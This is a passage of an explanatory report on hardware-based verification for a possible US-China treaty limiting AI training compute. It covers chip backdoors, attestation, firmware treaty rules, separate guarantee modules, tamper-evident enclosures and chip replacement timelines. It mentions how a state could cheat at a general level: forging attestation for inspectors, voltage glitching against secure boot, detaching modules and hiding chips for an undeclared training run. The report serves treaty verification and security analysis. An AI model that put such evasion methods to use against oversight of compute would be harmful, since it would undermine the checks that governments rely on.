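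How much sampling helps also depends on who made the alteration. If the designer planted the flaw, every chip contains it, so one sample is enough if inspectors can recognize the flaw. If someone on the shipping route altered 1% of the chips, the sample must be large enough to include an altered one. If a single altered chip can do the damage, sampling 300 of 100,000 chips has a 0.3% chance of finding it. Harack and colleagues give the example of one modified chip inside a trusted group of accelerators, where it could read large amounts of unencrypted data. Sampling is thus much better suited to exposing a hidden training run, which needs hundreds of chips, than to finding a single chip used for spying.

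### Depending less on the maker

An open design such as Caliptra makes step 1 unnecessary and lets anyone attempt step 5, but inspectors still have to check the silicon. One option is to put the security functions on a simple chip with much larger transistors. Harack and colleagues note that microscopes can reliably image such chips. The chip would be far too slow to train models, so it would sit outside the accelerator as a separate verification module. Petrie and Aarne likewise expect a dedicated processor to be easier to audit than firmware on a proprietary chip. However, an attacker can detach a separate module more easily than a block inside the accelerator.

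States could also use security chips from different makers in parallel. For example, a Chinese and an American chip could monitor the same server, and a report would count only if both signed it. Neither country could then forge a report without the key in the other's chip. But both chips would sign false data if the accelerator supplied it to them. A second chip also makes spying easier, because either chip might have a backdoor. Either country could also block reports by making its own chip fail.

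The same idea works for the computation itself. The verifying state could ask for a declared program in a form that runs on its own hardware, then compare its results with the inspected state's. Baker and colleagues argue that a backdoored chip would then have to behave almost like one without a backdoor to escape notice.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are chips whose circuits the owner sets up after manufacture by loading a design file. The manufacturer doesn't know which part of the chip will later hold the signing key, so it has trouble targeting that part with a Trojan. It could still tamper with the part that loads the file. FPGAs also can't replace accelerators, because emulating an AI chip on them has an overhead of roughly 10,000 times, according to an expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed. FPGAs therefore make sense only for small jobs, such as checking signatures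 or handling network traffic.

The most thorough approach is for both states to design and build the hardware together. American and Soviet teams jointly developed nuclear verification equipment during the Cold War. For AI, Harack and colleagues suggest either a similar joint team or fully public development with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. Joint production of the accelerators themselves looks unlikely, because companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC guard their methods as trade secrets, and their governments treat these as security assets. Baker and colleagues reply that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of this information, and that a treaty could require disclosure of only the relevant parts of a design.

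Disclosure could also help with reference values, which the verifying state would otherwise have to take from the maker. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states simulate a correct start-up together in a shielded environment and record the measurements it produces. The states would still need an environment that both trust.

### Is the maker's reputation enough?

One objection to all this effort is that a global chip company would never risk its business on a backdoor. Chinese commentators made this point in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) during the H20 dispute, saying that a confirmed backdoor would severely damage NVIDIA's worldwide sales. The objection has some historical support. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption device with keys that officials could obtain. According to CSIS, European and Asian firms responded by selling alternatives, and American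 companies lost business.

Customers could reject the Clipper chip because Washington had announced it. A company's reputation suffers only from things that people can discover, and inspectors can't yet search a modern accelerator for a Trojan. The risk to reputation is a good reason to doubt that a maker would put a crude backdoor in every H20, since thousands of engineers might stumble on it. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that the maker would forge a certificate and show it only to treaty inspectors, because no other customer would ever see it.

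An accusation can also damage an honest chipmaker's reputation without proof. NVIDIA's standing in China fell over one that nobody has publicly substantiated. Both China and the United States could also question the company's independence. The White House helped NVIDIA's chief executive return to his job in November 2026. A month later, The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had passed on Chinese customers' suggestions about the conditions for US chip sales.

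The argument hardly works for Huawei. The United States restricts trade with the company, so Huawei has few American sales to lose by deceiving American inspectors. It might worry about losing buyers in other countries, but pressure from a government that wanted a forged report could outweigh that concern.

### Can a closed block serve a treaty at all?

The opposite objection is that a treaty should ignore any security block whose design outsiders can't read, because its maker controls what it reports. This is right when a report favors the maker's own country and no other evidence supports it. If Huawei's closed block signs such a report for a Chinese data center, the United States has little more than a Chinese company's promise.

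As a general rule, however, the objection is too broad. It would also rule out open blocks such as Caliptra, because nobody can fully check a block inside a 5-nanometer chip with current microscopes. A closed block can also be adequate for one of the two states. If a Chinese data center uses NVIDIA GPUs, Washington has good reason to believe NVIDIA's signatures, since the company would gain little by helping China deceive the United States. Beijing would worry about backdoors, but it could reduce that risk by keeping the GPUs offline.

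A security processor that a state distrusts is still useful if other evidence, such as an electricity meter's readings, can show that the processor's reports are false. Both states would have to trust the meter, but it needs no advanced transistors, so they could agree on its design, build it on an old production line and take apart as many copies as they liked.

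## What could a firmware update fix, and what needs new hardware?

Inspectors can put an electricity meter on a server without the chip maker's help, but most of the other changes a treaty would need involve the maker, and some take much longer than others. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie and Aarne, distinguishes between changing the server's software, changing the accelerator's firmware, adding a device to finished accelerators, and changing the design of new ones.

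| Change | What it could remedy | Who must cooperate | Estimated time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software on the server | No signed record of code and data | The inspected state; the CPU's maker, which certifies the keys | 1–4 years |
| Signed firmware on existing accelerators | Reports without any information on jobs; no licenses | The accelerator's maker; the owner, who installs the update | 1–3 years |
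| Separate verification module | Dependence on the maker's closed firmware | Both states and a manufacturer they both accept | 2–5 years |
| New accelerator design | Flaws in fixed code, reporting that the owner can avoid, weak counters and key storage | The accelerator's maker and its factory | 3.7–7.9 years |

Petrie and Aarne's estimate for a new design includes the years until older chips fall behind. The other estimates, by Scher and Thiergart, cover research and development.

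### Software on the server

The inspected state can install new software on its servers without asking anyone. Tools from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab already use the CPU's protected environment to sign a record of a training job. At first, an auditor would have to read the detailed logs. Later versions could check the job automatically by having developers build their models through an interface that blocks forbidden jobs, by scanning the code, or by testing a specific claim the developer makes about it. The server would then sign only the result, and the auditor would never see the code.

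The owner can also start the server without this software. Petrie and Aarne think that even when the software is running, it is probably not secure against a sophisticated owner with unrestricted physical access. In a treaty, they would use it as a stopgap until better hardware exists. The checking programs could later move to that hardware if it had access to the same information, so they are worth writing now even for people who distrust today's chips.

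### Treaty rules in the GSP

A firmware update changes the programs inside the accelerator, where the owner can't install its own code. On an NVIDIA GPU, the obvious place for treaty rules is the GSP, the processor that manages the GPU and communicates with the driver. Millions of GPUs already contain one. Petrie and Aarne call processors of this kind especially promising because they can access the chip's state and are on the same piece of silicon as the computing units. They cite a description of the GSP as having full access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers.

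An update could first add usage data to the attestation report. H100s have counters for operations, memory accesses, traffic and power draw, according to a RAND analysis cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. NVIDIA could presumably leave these counters on in full confidential-computing mode and have the GSP sign their readings. The GPU wouldn't need a trustworthy clock if inspectors regularly sent it a new nonce to include in a signed reading. They would know it produced the reading after they chose the nonce and before they received the answer. If two readings 24 hours apart differed by 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, the verifying state would know, rather than have to guess, that the GPU had averaged 40% of its peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

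A firmware update could meter a chip's use with counters that NVIDIA made for debugging, which programs can reach through firmware interfaces. Of the three metering designs that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares, this is the cheapest and the weakest against a determined owner. The paper recommends it for domestic regulation of cooperative cloud companies. The same update could add licenses that expire. Scher and Thiergart considered such licenses one to three years away on existing chips, and thought them very unlikely to be secure against a state unless inspectors add something like security cameras.

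The GSP could count and log, but it could hardly check the GPU's arithmetic. Petrie and Aarne would like a processor that enforces treaty rules to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 units that do a Blackwell GPU's calculations. For a chip that does 10¹⁵ operations per second, that means about 5 × 10¹² per second, whereas a small control processor typically manages a few billion. The GSP could have the GPU's own units repeat the work, but the check would then rely on the same hardware it was meant to test.

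Petrie and Aarne also name the main objections. The design is proprietary, NVIDIA must sign any change, and auditors would find it harder to confirm that firmware works as intended on a closed chip than on a dedicated processor. How much each objection counts depends on who inspects whom. If American inspectors visited a Chinese cluster of NVIDIA GPUs, they could accept treaty rules in the GSP fairly easily. The Chinese side would be installing an American company's program, with access to all of the GPU's memory, after its own regulator had accused NVIDIA of back doors. On Ascend chips the positions would be reversed, with Huawei writing the program that reports on Chinese training runs.

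NVIDIA could weaken the first objection by letting experts from both states read and compile the code. The signing problem is harder to solve on existing chips. NVIDIA could sign a small loader that starts the treaty program only if both states have signed that program, much as GSP-FMC checks GSP-RM today. But NVIDIA could later sign a different loader, and the chips would accept that one too. The chips themselves wouldn't enforce joint signing, so the states would have to rely on NVIDIA's promise not to replace the loader and on inspectors who compare hashes.

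A firmware update cannot repair code in read-only memory. This limits defenses against voltage glitching, the most common physical attack on secure boot, in which an attacker disturbs the power supply to make the chip accept a false signature. One defense is to repeat the signature check and compare the results, but if the vulnerable check is in the boot ROM, the maker can add the repeated check only to new chips.

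### What only new silicon can provide

Today an owner can take a GPU out of confidential-computing mode or keep using it after it fails attestation. Baker and colleagues count switching off an optional secure boot as tampering, which inspectors need to be able to detect. In a new design, the boot ROM could keep the computing units locked until the reporting firmware runs, with no setting to skip this step. An attacker might then look for the one circuit that holds the lock. A design by Petrie that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes spreads the lock over the whole chip:

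- Each chip contains about 10,000 small security blocks, and each block controls a different piece of logic that the chip needs.
- A block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the block stops its piece of logic and the chip produces errors.
- A signed license refills the allowance. Each block checks the signature itself against a public key in read-only memory.

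Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of them. According to the survey, 40,000 transistors are probably too few once designers add protection against glitches and side channels, and the blocks are exposed because they are spread across the chip with no shared protective boundary. The blocks are also designed to enforce licenses, which few states would accept.

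For reporting alone, the most valuable new circuits would be counters that only go up, keep their values when the power goes off, and can be read but not changed by firmware. Restarting the GPU with older firmware would then no longer hide the GPU's earlier activity. A license for a fixed number of operations needs only the counter, but a license that expires on a certain date also needs a clock that keeps running while the chip is unplugged, and therefore a battery.

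Keys need better storage too. Security experts interviewed by Baker and colleagues often recommended a hardware security module, a region of the chip that handles only keys and cryptography. The H100's GSP probably signs the attestation reports, but it also does many other jobs. A physically unclonable function would go further by deriving the key from tiny manufacturing differences whenever the chip needs it, so the switched-off chip would hold no stored key for a microscope to read. The key would still pass through the chip's wiring while in use, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a well-equipped laboratory could try to read it there.

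Tamper evidence needs no new accelerator if the protection goes around the chip. An enclosure can surround one circuit board, a tray, a rack or even the whole data center. Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit one particular accelerator. Inspectors would prefer that nobody ever open them, but hardware breaks. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per accelerator, a cluster of 1,024 would have about 30 in the same period. Some repairs would require breaking a seal, unless the operator installed spare accelerators inside the enclosure and left the broken ones in place.

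Heat is the other difficulty. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or liquid through while keeping tools out. A few small cryptographic devices from IBM and Private Machines, which hold the highest US security certification, have not been publicly broken, but they give off far less heat.

### How long replacement takes

Petrie and Aarne estimate roughly that makers would need one to four years to add new security hardware to all leading accelerators. The chips then have to replace the old ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation's launch, the previous one is no longer useful for frontier development. Together this gives

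1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years at best and 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years at worst

counted from the day the maker starts work. If NVIDIA started in January 2027, chips without the new features would fall behind between about September 2030 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne's own goal was deployment at scale by 2027, which integrated hardware could not have met even if work had begun when they wrote in April 2025.

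The second part of the sum depends on how fast companies buy accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of all installed NVIDIA chips grew about 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, if every chip installed after the launch has the new features, the old chips' share of computing power after t years is 2.3⁻ᵗ, or about 11% after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9 years. The table shows how long reaching the same shares would take at other growth rates.

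| Yearly growth in installed computing power | Until old chips fall behind | Total with design time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7-fold | 4.2–6.1 years | 5.2–10.1 years |
| 2.3-fold (early 2025 estimate) | 2.7–3.9 years | 3.7–7.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.0–3.0 years | 3.0–7.0 years |

A much faster build-out in 2026 and after would therefore save less than a year, while a slowdown could add two years. The design time doesn't depend on purchases. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a separate estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for sufficiently wide deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Its best case is a little longer than the earlier estimate's, and its worst case is nearly the same.

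For a treaty, though, the old chips would remain a problem long after they had fallen behind the frontier. The forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 317 accelerators for a year. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. If 1,500 of those, one in a thousand of the lower figure, stayed in an undeclared building, they could finish the run in about 77 days. Inspectors would have to find the old chips and seal or destroy them. In an example from Baker and colleagues, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

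*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that the time to demand such changes is limited. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so a few governments can currently require new features in nearly all of them. The survey projects that this leverage will erode by about 2032 in its pessimistic scenario and 2036 in its optimistic one. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to impose the features on unwilling states, but less so for a treaty between the United States and China, because each government could order its own chip makers to comply.

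### A module beside the accelerator

A separate device avoids the wait for new accelerators. The most developed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that contains one or more accelerators and a "guarantee processor", an open-source chip that sits between them and the rest of the data center. The processor can read the instructions and data that go in and out, and it can sign claims such as "this model was trained with less than X operations" without revealing the exact number. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its keys and, optionally, disables the accelerator for good.

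A guarantee processor can also control which accelerators work together, because it encrypts everything that leaves its enclosure. Petrie and Aarne propose this procedure:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor asks an outside authority to approve its connections, possibly with limits on time or bandwidth, and receives the public keys of the approved devices.
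3. Each guarantee processor picks a random session key, encrypts it with those public keys and sends it out.
4. The receiving processors decrypt the session key and use it to read the sender's data.

Whoever approves the connections knows the size and layout of every cluster, which an NVIDIA attestation report doesn't include. In step 3, a sender shares the same session key with all its partners, so somebody who breaks one enclosure could read or forge the traffic of every device that sends to it.

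The encryption takes more computing power on faster connections. At about 75 operations per byte, encrypting an H100's PCIe traffic of 128 gigabytes per second would take the equivalent of about 0.5% of its computing power. Encrypting NVLink traffic, at 900 gigabytes per second, would take about 3%, and encrypting traffic to and from the accelerator's own memory would take about 11%. In practice, dedicated circuits would do this work.

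A first version could be built into existing parts of a server. Petrie and Aarne favor the network interface controller, which connects an accelerator to the rest of the cluster. Modern ones have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and customers can replace them. Amazon, for example, uses its own in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks. A device there wouldn't monitor the NVLink traffic inside the rack. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each GPU, 72 GPUs would need about 4.4 years for the forbidden run, so a state that wanted to finish sooner would have to connect several racks and send traffic through the device. If GPUs were four or five times as fast, one rack could finish in about a year without sending that traffic, and this placement would no longer be enough.

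The plug-in module that manages a server is easier to replace because the accelerators' speed doesn't depend on it. But it is off the main data path, so an attacker can feed it false readings more easily. A card in a free PCIe slot has the same weakness. Either one could try to read the GPU's memory directly, but NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode blocks third-party devices from doing this, so NVIDIA would still have to help.

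### On the die or beside it

| | Block on the accelerator's die | Separate module |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data access | Instructions, memory and counters inside the chip | Data that passes through it, plus outside measurements |
| Removal | Means altering the chip itself | Owner can detach it unless an enclosure prevents this |
| Auditability | Closed on today's GPUs; very small transistors even if the design is open | Simple open design on an older process that inspectors can image |
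| Use across makers | New work for every chip family | Largely the same device for NVIDIA, AMD and Ascend |
| Repair of a design flaw | May require a new accelerator | Requires a new module |

The case for building security into the chip itself is strongest where a treaty needs precise numbers, because a block on the chip can count operations directly, while a separate module has to infer them from traffic or power draw. Baker and colleagues therefore think outside devices suit rules that tolerate a fairly large margin of error. A built-in block is also present in every chip that leaves the factory. Modules have to be manufactured and installed separately, up to one per accelerator, and a smuggler could divert accelerators before their modules are installed.

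The case for the module is stronger when the two states distrust each other's chip makers, because its designers can put security first and the states can replace a flawed module without replacing the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in typical cases and 5% if regulation required it. On a $30,000 accelerator, that would be $300 to $1,500, but even a simple device may be expensive if both states have to audit it and few are made.

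Modules block connections to accelerators that lack them, but if an owner removes every module from a cluster, the accelerators can still connect to each other. A separate module therefore depends on inspectors or on an enclosure that destroys the accelerator if someone tampers with it, whereas a lock on the die could work without either. Separate modules are well suited to detecting violations while a treaty is in force, but not to restraining a state that decides to leave it.

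Putting a guarantee processor in memory chips might be a compromise. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processors to high-bandwidth memory, which every leading accelerator uses. A guarantee processor there would have direct access to a model's weights, be difficult to remove and fit several makers' accelerators. But it would require new chips, and both states would have to trust the memory makers as well.

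### What is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, rates 20 mechanisms by maturity. Those rated "near-term" need engineering but no fundamental research, those rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and those rated "speculative" are only concepts. Scher and Thiergart's estimates, from November 2024, are in years.

| Mechanism | 2026 rating | 2024 estimate |
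| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | Deployable now | Under 1 year |
| Bandwidth limits between groups of chips | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative on the chip | Under 1 year |
| Location checks by response time | Near-term in software | 2–4 years |
| Licenses enforced by the chip | Requires R&D | 1–3 years on existing chips |
| Workload attestation in a trusted execution environment | Requires R&D | 1–4 years |
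| Checking a declared training run by re-running parts | Requires R&D | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart agree with the 2026 survey about inspections and disagree with it most about bandwidth limits. They consider these limits one of the most promising options because operators could set them up with existing network equipment. The 2026 survey warns that training over slow connections is improving quickly. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and in one such run the sites exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. Leading models are far larger, and nobody knows whether the method will work for models that large. For now, bandwidth limits would probably make cheating slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

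The 2026 survey is more optimistic about location checks than Scher and Thiergart are. It cites an estimate that the checks would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, and NVIDIA's tracking service for overseas cloud providers has since begun to estimate location in software. But Scher and Thiergart asked whether a chip could keep its key secret from a state that owns the chip, and that remains in doubt.

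Petrie and colleagues estimated that a version of flexHEG beside the chip could go from design to testing in less than two years, and that a version on the chip would take perhaps three to five. The remaining time has not become much shorter, since the survey reported seventeen months later that nobody had built the main design or tested it against physical attacks. The estimates count years of funded work, so treaty negotiators would need to know how much of that work has begun. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. They hope that demand for better protection of AI models, along with US export controls, will drive much of the development.

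### Starting with the chips that exist

A treaty could come into force before any of these changes if inspectors had enough access. Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors allowed to read the code on a cluster can tell training from inference without a new chip. Counting accelerators, sealing servers and installing cameras are possible within months. Today's attestation reports could serve as an inventory of the 1,024 chips. Baker and colleagues also suggest starting with the methods that are closest to ready, such as whistleblower programs, and replacing insecure chips later.

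Code access is intrusive because it would expose what Scher and Thiergart expect to be among a government's most sensitive secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons. A state might refuse it for a minor agreement but accept it in a crisis, when there would be no time to develop an alternative. Temporary access would be easier to accept. In one of their proposals, inspectors read the code once, record the power draw and network traffic of approved jobs, and then watch only for deviations. They would have to return whenever the jobs changed, which could be every few weeks on a research cluster.

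A weak first system could also become permanent, because replacing it costs money and both governments have declared it good enough. The treaty could guard against this by setting dates by which chips without certain features must leave declared clusters. Chip makers would need to know the required features years ahead, but not the treaty's final rules. A small open security block, protected counters and room for several signers' keys would support almost any rule, and firmware could add the rules later.
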